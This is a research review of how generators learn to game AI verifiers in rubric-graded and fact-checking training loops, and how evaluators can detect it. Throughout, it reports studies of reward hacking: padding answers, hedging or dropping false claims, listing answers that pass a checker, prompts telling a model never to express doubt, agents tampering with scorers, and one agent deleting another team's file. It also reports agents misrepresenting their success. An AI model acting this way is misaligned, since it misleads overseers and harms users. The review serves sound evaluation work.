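To separate real improvement from exploitation, the researchers examined the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. The table shows an invented example of an answer about treating a nosebleed.

| Criterion | Weight | Training verifier, before → now | Panel members who reject it |
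|---|---|---|---|
| Pinch the nose for ten minutes | 5 | Not met → met | 3 |
| Name three signs of an emergency | 3 | Not met → met | 2 |
| Do not lie down | 2 | Not met → met | 0 |
| See a doctor if nosebleeds recur | 4 | Met → met | 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The last criterion doesn't count because the model already had credit for it. The whole panel rejects only the first, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. A majority vote would also reject the second and raise the rate to 80%, so the unanimous rule is more cautious.

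| Training verifier | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The model trained with the weak verifier improved at first. In medicine, its reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that level. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters were no more resistant to the weak verifier's errors, and their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

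The exploitation rate could rise without any new exploitation because it ignores lost credits. A criterion that the verifier credits, rejects and credits again counts as newly credited twice, and such fluctuations make up more of the new credits once a model stops improving. The falling reference and HealthBench scores are therefore stronger evidence that training had gone wrong. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

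### How undeserved credit arises

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. The researchers sorted them into three types, illustrated here with invented criteria for a biography of Clara Venning.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | Text that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting part of the criterion is enough | 36.0% | Says that she described a coral in 1958 | "She described a new coral." |
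| Unstated content counts as stated | 34.6% | Says that she studied in Glasgow | "She trained in the west of Scotland." |
| A loose match is enough | 29.4% | Says that she described a new species | "She was an authority on corals." |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of mistake were nearly the same for both and stayed stable during training. The researchers conclude that the mistakes reflect limits of rubric grading in general. But their sorting method may have made the mistakes look more alike. GPT-5.4 summarised each mistake in one sentence, under instructions not to mention the subject matter, and a smaller GPT model then classified the sentences.

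All three types reward text that comes close to the required fact without stating it. Search-based claim checkers can make similar mistakes about evidence, such as accepting a page that confirms the coral but not the year.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A model can also score well on a correctly applied rubric and still give worse answers. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

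| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Many of the factuality rewards described earlier had the opposite effect.

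The size of the disagreement depends partly on the judges' instructions. Even without the rubrics, the judges were still told to penalise padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The result was closer on HealthBench questions, where the rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the original model's answers in 57% of cases.

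### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also tested a measure that needs no outside verifier. They call it the self-internalisation gap, and it compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in its prompt:

1. Put the rubric in the prompt and sample ten answers to each question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model gives these answers with the rubric in the prompt.
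3. Compute the same average for the same answers with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

Suppose the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less probable. A gap near zero means the model already writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

This works as a target because the model does far better when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model's reference score was 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

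Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the reference score (0.91 to 0.97). Any two measures that rise through most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training score peaked at or near the end, even when the reference score had started to fall long before.

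In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training score's peak. The gap's peak was an accurate signal of when to stop, but stopping late lowered the reference score only slightly in these runs.

The gap can't show which criteria the model is exploiting. It also can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the model's writing matches the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Using the gap for factual precision would require a written description of what the verifier rewards, and "make only supported claims" is much less specific than a list of points to cover.

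### Cheaper signals

Simple counts can also reveal a change in the model's behaviour. In the medical checker study, a monitor could have caught the shortcuts by tracking the answers' length, the number of searches and the language, and the useless checker by tracking its share of neutral verdicts. These counts are very easy to compute, but the researchers did not test them as alarms, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

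Monitoring should cover both increases and decreases in answer length, but a change in length is ambiguous evidence of gaming. In the Scale AI medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Exploitation was greater with the weak verifier, but a monitor based on length alone would have flagged both runs.

Counting claims can reveal an increase in errors that factual precision misses. As the medical answers met more of the criteria for including something, they contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01), so precision stayed about the same.

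Comparisons of rubric scores with false claims have to follow the same questions through training. Hard questions tend to have both low scores and many false claims, so pooling all questions hid the increase in false claims that came with higher scores on the same question.

### When both verifiers share a blind spot

If a reference verifier accepts the same false claims as the training verifier, it can't expose them, and both scores rise together. The exploitation rate can even fall while the model gets worse, as in this invented example with 100 equally weighted new credits at each stage.

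| Stage | Deserved | Undeserved, panel rejects | Undeserved, panel accepts | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 40% |
| Late | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 50% |

The Scale AI researchers acknowledge that they could not rule this out. The three models on their panel came from different companies, but each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Against medical and science experts, each model scored a macro-F1 of only 79 to 81, and their unanimous rejections scored about 80. These figures come from different answers and different measures, and experts also disagree with one another. Still, requiring all three models to agree apparently did not bring the verdicts closer to the experts'.

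The experts also labelled ordinary answers by older GPT-4 models. A model trained against a verifier may concentrate on the unusual cases that are rare in such a sample. People would need to label answers from late in training to check whether the panel can still recognise those cases.

In a fact-checking loop, two different models can also miss the same errors because they read the same search results. Giving them different sources would help, but two sources can disagree widely even when the generator is exploiting neither, as web search and Wikipedia did in the experiment by Amatya and colleagues. The size of the gap between two fact-checkers is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and a monitor should check whether the gap grows during training.

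### Auditing the method as well as the answer

When a verifier checks only the final answer, a separate audit can examine the method. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited how language models reached correct answers to science and mathematics problems. They counted a solution as a hack if it replaced the step the problem was meant to test with a guess, a partial search or a remembered formula. The rate of hacks rose from 2.2% on ordinary problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

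It can be hard to distinguish a hack from a legitimate solution. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six of them multiplied to the right number. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it bypasses the number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so matching the product proves the answer correct. The shortcut matters only if the aim was to test the derivation.

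Ren and colleagues' automatic auditor sees the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. To measure its accuracy, they had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions from a pool chosen to contain many shortcuts. The experts classed 35.2% as hacks and the auditor 32.4%. Although these totals are similar, the auditor found only 61% of the hacks the experts identified. Together, the figures imply that the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged. Ren and colleagues describe their published rates as lower bounds, but false positives could also inflate them.

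Verifier gaming seems easier to detect in programming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, such as programs that hard-code the expected outputs. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Ren and colleagues also told models to avoid shortcuts and let them abstain. With the strongest instruction, accuracy on a hard set of mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and abstentions rose from zero to 27.3%. The share of answers that were correct but reached by a shortcut fell from 9.4% to 2.1%, while the share that were correct without one fell from 41.2% to 35.2%.

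For factual writing, a comparable audit would check whether the generator had opened a source before citing it, or had evidence for a date before stating it. The audit would need a record of the searches and documents as well as the finished text.

### Making the exploit readable

All these methods look for signs of an exploit in the model's outputs or probabilities. Training stores what the model learns in billions of weights, which nobody can read directly. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) instead optimised the model's written instructions without changing its weights.

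GEPA runs a model on a batch of tasks, then shows the answers and rewards to a second language model, which rewrites the first model's instructions. If the new instructions earn more reward on the same batch, they join a pool of candidates for further rewriting. An exploit that raises the reward is therefore likely to appear in the instructions in plain English.

One of their three test tasks resembles a fact-checking loop. The model links two words through set phrases, such as "deep down", and then lists reasons each link might be invalid. The grader reads the whole response, so honest criticism can lead it to reject a link. One optimised prompt instructed the model to call every link valid and never "express doubt about your own answer". With this prompt, the model failed to give genuine self-criticism in 92% of responses. It scored 0.63 on the reward but only 0.24 on a stricter measure,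 which judged the links without the commentary and gave separate credit for honest criticism.

The AI reviewers in the defensive-writing study rewarded added doubts, but this grader penalized them, so a generator could learn to add or omit caveats depending on how its verifier reacts to them. In this case, hiding the commentary from the grader would remove the incentive.

Among models that often exploited the reward, the optimised prompts described the exploit more consistently than did the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison favours the prompts because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that need no written reasoning. When they had a language model delete the exploit's description from the prompt, exploitation fell and the stricter score rose.

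That editor had a specific exploit to remove, and it left another in place. One edited prompt still included advice to link "aircraft" to "completion" through "the", on the grounds that "the aircraft" and "the completion" are phrases. Neither is a set phrase, but the prompt included a note that such pairs scored well. A person reading the prompt could spot this second exploit without looking for it.

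The method has several limits as a test of a planned reward:

- The optimising models were reluctant to suggest exploits, so most experiments explicitly asked for them.
- In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so some of what training teaches may never appear in a prompt.
- A few prompts led to exploitation without describing it.
- A prompt has no need to mention something the model already does. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt said, and the optimised prompts did not mention it.

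The last limit matters most for factual writing, because models already write vague and obvious claims without being told to. Optimising a prompt is still a useful first test that takes fairly little compute, since reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model runs.

### How often current models cheat

Tests of finished models show how often they exploit a task when they get the chance. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tasks, which span 11 environments. An agent could cheat by tampering with its scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or overstepping a limit. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte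 file another team was using.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Some of the newest models rarely cheat on these tasks, but the tracker only compares models with one another, so it can't show whether cheating has declined over time. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% in 13 earlier models, but older results like these can't serve as a baseline because rates depend heavily on the tasks.

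In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably report it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 such tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given it. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

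Serious cases seem less common in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions.

None of these tests covers long factual texts, where a model may be able to exploit a verifier just by being vague or leaving out a detail. A low rate of cheating on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios, but the earlier GPT-6-astra added the most ungrounded qualifications when revising scientific papers.

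## Tests that tell a correction from a rewording

A reference verifier can reveal that a score rose for the wrong reasons, but even an accurate verifier gives a higher score when the generator deletes false claims or weakens them until they are true, instead of correcting them. To find out which happened, an evaluator has to follow each claim from the draft to the revised text.

### An account of every claim

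The evaluator lists the claims in the draft, uses good sources to label each one true or false, and then looks for each one in the revision. The table shows the possible outcomes for two claims from a draft biography of Clara Venning, which gave the wrong birth year and the right university.

| Outcome | Claim in the draft | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Born in 1921 (false) | She was born in 1923. |
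| Retracted | Born in 1921 (false) | There is no evidence that she was born in 1921. |
| Hedged | Born in 1921 (false) | She may have been born in 1921. |
| Reworded | Born in 1921 (false) | Her year of birth was 1921. |
| Dropped | Born in 1921 (false) | (No year of birth) |
| True and kept | Studied in Glasgow (true) | She was a student in Glasgow. |
| True and lost | Studied in Glasgow (true) | (No university) |
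| Newly false | Studied in Glasgow (true) | She studied in Edinburgh. |

A true claim also counts as lost if the revision weakens it so much that the reader no longer learns the fact. Claims that appear only in the revision need labels too, and the false ones count as newly false.

The list of claims has to start from the draft, because an extractor that reads only the revised text may skip a hedged claim such as "she may have been born in 1921". The score would then leave out the false year even though it is still in the text.

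Suppose a draft contains 12 true claims and 8 false ones, and three systems revise it. Each keeps the 12 true claims and leaves one false claim unchanged.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims corrected | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| False claims hedged | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| False claims dropped | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| New true claims added | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| True claims / claims extracted | 17 / 18 | 12 / 13 | 17 / 18 |
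| Factual precision | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| F1@20 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The precision scores are almost the same, but only System A made any corrections. F1@20 gives System B a lower score for its missing detail, but it can't distinguish System A from System C, which deleted its mistakes and added five easy facts about something else.

Correction isn't always possible. If the draft mentions an invented book, there may be no real book to put in its place, and the best outcome is to delete the claim or openly retract it. The evaluator should note which false claims the system could have corrected from the available sources, and calculate the correction rate from those alone. If the sources had the right information for only the five claims that System A corrected, it corrected everything it could. If they had it for none of the eight, System B was right to delete five, but its two hedges still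 left false suggestions in the text.

### Attribution and preservation

The idea of scoring a revision on two counts goes back to RARR, the 2022 system that searched for evidence about a finished text and edited the parts that disagreed with it. Gao and colleagues called their two measures attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of sentences that the retrieved evidence, at most five passages, fully supports. Preservation is

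I × max(1 − E/L, 0)

where I is 1 if human raters judge that the revision completely keeps the original intent and 0 if it doesn't, E is the number of single-character edits, and L is the length of the original.

"RARR: Researching and Revising What Language Models Say, Using Language Models" compares RARR with an earlier editing system, EFEC, on passages that a language model had written to answer factual questions. Attribution to evidence started at 35.4%. EFEC raised it to 48.3% and RARR only to 43.4%, but EFEC's score for preserving the original text was 10.4%, while RARR's was 83.1%. EFEC often cut a passage to a single sentence, which is easier to support than several. One passage named the head of an Indian pay commission, correctly dated its creation to 2014 and wrongly dated its report to 2016. EFEC kept only the year of creation, while RARR changed 2016 to 2015, and both revisions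 received full attribution scores.

Attribution doesn't guarantee truth, as Gao and colleagues point out. One passage claimed that California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search for that sentence found an article that supported it, but a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

Preservation penalises large edits even when a bad passage needs them, and its edit count can favour a hedge over a correction. Adding "may have" to the claim that Venning won the Darwin Medal takes nine single-character edits, counting spaces. Replacing the medal with her honorary doctorate takes more than twice as many. The human rating of intent is a partial safeguard. It also covers a problem Huang notes in his review, that a well-supported edit can change what the text was meant to convey.

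Neither measure tests whether the rest of the text is still consistent after an edit. RARR changed the number of fingers the cartoon character Homer Simpson has from five to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. It also tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence, including some that were invented. A claim account would record both problems, but someone has to label the claims, whereas Gao and colleagues' measures need no correct answers.

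### Outside verifiers and known answers

The simplest control is to recheck the revised claims with a verifier that the loop doesn't use. Evasion shows up when the loop's verifier starts accepting a claim that the outside verifier still rejects. The exploitation rate is based on the same comparison. The outside verifier should come from a different model family than the generator, because *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own.

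Known answers are a stronger control because they don't depend on any verifier's judgement. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) used them to test repairs to answers about company accounts. It looks up the relevant figures in a company's filing and establishes the formula without using the model's answer. A solver then checks whether the answer follows. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the filing lists $34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for sales and administration, so the answer must be $62,151 million.

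A repair counts only if the new answer matches the known answer and passes VeriFin. An answer that passes without matching is a false acceptance, and the reverse is a false rejection. Passing a weaker verifier would be little evidence that an answer is correct. When Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions, a language-model judge accepted 87 of its wrong answers, while VeriFin accepted none.

The table shows the share of rejected wrong answers that each model repaired on the same question set. The generic retry included only a request to revise the calculation, while the guided attempts included VeriFin's diagnosis.

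| Attempts | Qwen3-30B | Fin-o1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic retry | 6.5% | 26.1% | 23.1% |
| One guided attempt | 46.3% | 57.0% | 40.5% |
| Up to three guided attempts | 47.7% | 69.9% | 55.6% |

These are real corrections, but the rows can't be compared fairly because Hall and colleagues scored each condition on a different subset of answers. They also describe the results as exploratory. The diagnosis can include the filed figures and the formula, which leaves the model little to do but the arithmetic. A fact-checker that has found no evidence for a claim can't provide comparable information.

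### The same draft with generic feedback

When a model revises its draft with feedback, it gets both a verdict and another attempt. To separate their effects, an evaluator can have the model revise the same draft but replace the verdict with a general warning that something may be wrong.

*CLAIMSCOPE* (Akhtar, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 72 mathematical claims, 39 of them false. The model had to judge each claim, identify what it covers, and supply a counterexample and a repair if it was false. One false claim gives a formula for a quantity that doubles at each step and then has an input added to it. Starting at 1 with two inputs of 1, the quantity goes to 3 and then 7, but the formula gives 10. A program checked the model's counterexamples and reported whether they worked, but supplied none of its own.

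The table compares the conditions. A complete audit needs the correct verdict, scope and repair. It must also give a working counterexample if the claim is false, or leave the counterexample blank if the claim is true.

| Condition | Right verdicts (of 72) | Working counterexamples (of 39) | Complete audits (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 46 | 15 | 18 |
| Generic feedback | 47 | 15 | 20 |
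| Verifier feedback | 46 | 23 | 25 |
| First draft plus a formatting rule | 46 | 23 | 25 |
| Always "valid" | 33 | 0 | 33 |

The generic warning in the second row accounts for two of the seven extra audits. Without that row, all seven would look like an effect of the verdicts. Akhtar examined the audits that succeeded with verifier feedback and failed with generic feedback. Every one followed a message that the number of steps in the counterexample didn't match the number of inputs. A simple rule that fixes this mismatch in the first drafts produces the same 25 complete audits without running the model again. The feedback therefore helped the model fill in a form properly, but there is no sign that it improved the mathematics.

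The difference between the two kinds of feedback is also uncertain. After grouping prompts that expressed the same claim, Akhtar found an advantage of 9.4 percentage points for verifier feedback, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19.8. The score itself is flawed, because a program that calls every claim valid (last row) completes more audits than the model did in any condition. A fact-checking loop can be tested for the same flaw by scoring an empty text and a one-sentence stub.

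In such a loop, the generic message could be "Some claims in this text may be wrong. Check them and revise." If factual precision rises as much with this message as with the real verdicts, the generator probably gained from general caution and not from the information in the verdicts. This is plausible because in the defensive-writing study, a request to satisfy reviewers was enough to make models weaken claims.

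A stricter version of the test also rejects some true claims. If the generator deletes or weakens whatever claim the rejection note names, it is following the verdict without checking it. The model that Prasad and colleagues trained with probes would fail this test, because it stopped defending any true claim that the probes wrongly flagged.

Running the loop on error-free drafts tests for the same habit, because any true claim it removes is a loss with no correction to offset it. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting Chinese professional writing, counts edits per 100 characters. The reference corrections average 0.72 edits in texts with both language and factual errors, 0.33 in texts with only factual errors, and none in error-free texts. One of the retrieval-based methods tested made far too many edits with every model.

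### Changing the words but not the claim

A verifier should give the same verdict on two sentences that make the same claim. To test this, the evaluator takes each claim that went from rejected to accepted and restates it plainly, as in "Clara Venning was born in 1921". If the revised wording passes and the plain version fails, the verifier accepted the claim because of its wording, not because of a change in the facts.

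The evaluator also needs to know how often harmless paraphrases flip a verdict when no generator is involved. Even a low rate matters, because repeated rewording gives a false claim more chances to pass, as repeated drafts did in the retry example. Either the search or the judgement can cause these flips, as the two queries about peaches show for the search.

The test is valid only if the paraphrases are equivalent to the original. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) rewrites competition problems and accepts a new version only if five language-model judges all agree that it is equivalent. Otherwise a model revises it, up to 15 times. The paper argues that a model too weak to solve a problem can still compare two versions of the problem if it is given the solution. Comparing single factual claims should be even easier, though all five judges can make the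 same mistake.

Removing qualifiers is a separate test because it deliberately changes a claim's strength. The evaluator deletes phrases such as "may have" and "reportedly", changes nothing else, and runs the verifier again. In the worked example, this adds System B's two hedged claims back to the count, which lowers its precision from 92% to 80% (12 of 15). System A's precision stays at 94%.

A lower score after the hedges are removed doesn't prove evasion, because a claim that was rightly hedged also fails without its hedge. The evaluator still has to check whether the sources settle the unhedged claim.

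Gao and colleagues used another test that works well against vagueness. They gave a language model the revised passage and a question the original had answered, and asked it to extract a short answer. If the question is when Venning was born, a corrected biography yields 1923, while one that mentions only the early 1920s yields no year. A loop that evades its verifier this way would therefore raise factual precision without making the extracted answers more accurate. After RARR's edits, the extracted answers to factual questions were about 5% more accurate, but accuracy fell slightly for yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning.

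### Changing the problem but not its logic

An answer can also pass because it fits the particular example the verifier checks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles in which the model has to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the directions. It therefore also passes an answer that merely lists the directions, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". The model gets these directions from the question, not from memorising the answer in training.

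To detect such lists, the researchers renamed every train and car, kept the colours and other properties, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because there is no longer a train 0. The test doesn't require another answer from the model or access to its reasoning, so it also works on commercial models.

GPT-5 took the shortcut in 4 of 1,000 puzzles, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano took it in 368. GPT-5 Mini never took it at its low reasoning setting, but did in 32 puzzles at medium and 83 at high. Most cases were on the harder puzzles. Some of the lists were worded as a rule, "a train goes east if it has this car, or this car, or this car", so someone reading quickly might have missed them.

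Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, since none of the models trained without it took shortcuts. The comparison between models is weak evidence for this, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models, which did have such training, took no shortcuts either.

A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual verifier and the other by its score on the renamed puzzles. In the first copy, the training score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The training score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. No gap appeared in the second copy. The experiment had one run per verifier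 and used one kind of puzzle.

If a loop revises a text from supplied documents, a team could test it by changing a person's name and dates consistently in the draft, the question and the documents. If the generator uses the documents, it will give the new date. If it gives the old date, it is relying on memory, and if it omits the date from both the original and the altered versions, it is avoiding the claim. The test doesn't suit a loop that searches the open web, because the team can't change the sources.

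### What human auditors need

All these tests need some labels from outside the loop. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run is sometimes not enough to tell how many answers are correct, and proposes auditing a sample. The auditors are usually people, who also make mistakes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how human judgement changes when training rewards answers that people would approve of. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. The reward for story answers came from models of human ratings, and the reward for programs came from two simple tests like those people tend to write. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program.

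| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the result wasn't due to a lack of effort. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

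However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward only how plausible an answer sounded. The answering model saw such short extracts that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but withheld the added text, so the older model may have been part of the cause. They tested only the general-preference reward and didn't repeat the human study. The original paper's lead author told them that the limited information was deliberate.

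The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but they do show that people in a hurry can be misled by a model trained with a reward computed without the facts. A fact-checking loop can produce the same conditions when its search finds nothing useful and the verifier judges the claim by how plausible it sounds.

More time and expertise help less than you might expect. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on subjects of their own choosing. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 120 contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least a quarter of the planted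 errors.

The specialists did much better when they could compare their verdicts with an AI agent's evidence. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three, with a stronger agent each time. In the first round, their final verdict was right 92% of the time when the agent was right, but only 49% of the time when it was wrong, and they never corrected a mistake that they and the agent had both made. If the agent that helps the auditors uses the same verifier or search engine as the loop, the auditors' labels will have the same blind spots.

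Auditors also disagree about how strict to be. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experienced fact-checkers judged about 300 claims from AI answers about the news. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.83 for experts who classified the types of source cited. The fact-checkers mostly agreed on the facts but differed over the standard, for example whether the evidence justified saying "most states". Senior experts settled these cases. The instructions were to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true if the matter was ambiguous. This rule is reasonable for news, but almost any hedged claim would pass it. Auditors of a revision therefore also need to check whether the new claim still conveys what the old one was meant to convey.

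The studies suggest some practical requirements for time, sources and blinding:

- *DeepFact* took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. Three minutes for a long document is too little.
- Auditors need the evidence that the loop's verifier used, the freedom to search beyond it, and the date of the text, since a claim may have been true when the model wrote it.
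- They should not know which system wrote a text or which version came first. Wen and colleagues hid which model had written each answer and showed nobody the same question twice, because people get better at a question they have seen before.

Blinding is harder when auditors have to compare two versions. One solution is to have some auditors judge single claims, mixed together from all versions, as true or false. Others see pairs of claims in random order and mark whether the two are equivalent, one is weaker, or they conflict. A program that has the real order can then combine the labels into the claim account.

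### A short protocol

A small team could run the main tests on an existing loop as follows.

1. Collect about 50 drafts that played no part in building the loop. Plant known errors in some, and include at least ten drafts with no errors.
2. List and label the claims in each draft before any revision. Mark which false claims the available sources could correct.
3. Revise every draft twice, once with the real verdicts and once with a generic warning. Allow the same number of rounds in both cases.
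4. Trace each claim into both revisions and fill in the claim account. Label any new claims.
5. Take the claims that went from rejected to accepted. Run them through the loop's verifier again in plain wording and without qualifiers, then through an outside verifier.
6. Have blinded auditors check all of these claims if there are fewer than 100, or a random 100 if there are more. Also give them a sample of the other claims and some hidden ones with known answers. If they find no evasion in 100 claims, the true rate could still be about 3%.
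7. Report corrections, hedges, deletions, lost true claims and new errors separately. Calculate the uncertainty from differences between drafts, because claims in the same draft are not independent.

The loop is correcting claims if it makes clearly more corrections with the real verdicts than with the generic warning, and if the outside verifier and the auditors confirm those corrections. If precision rises about equally with both kinds of feedback, or drops again without the qualifiers, the team should check the hedges and deletions before trusting the score.

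## Making a verifier harder to satisfy falsely

If these tests show that a generator passes its checks by evasion, the developer has to change the check. The right change depends on what is wrong with it, and the experiments so far point to four faults:

- Errors of judgement: the verifier accepts claims that its evidence does not support.
- Missing criteria: the verifier judges claims correctly but gives no credit for something readers want, such as detail.
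- Shared context: the verifier reads the generator's answer or reasoning before judging, and repeats its mistakes.
- A fixed target: the verifier stays the same while the generator adapts to its weaknesses.

Factuality rewards with several parts add missing criteria, stronger rubric verifiers make fewer judgement errors, and probes mainly reduce the compute needed for checking. Other methods pit the generator against an opponent, retrain the verifier, or limit what the verifier can read.

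### Arguing before a weaker judge

In debate training, a second model criticises the generator's answer before the verifier judges it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that true answers would be easier to defend than false ones.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. Each debate has four steps:

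1. The generator reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

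Training in both roles updates the same model. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate how certain it is.

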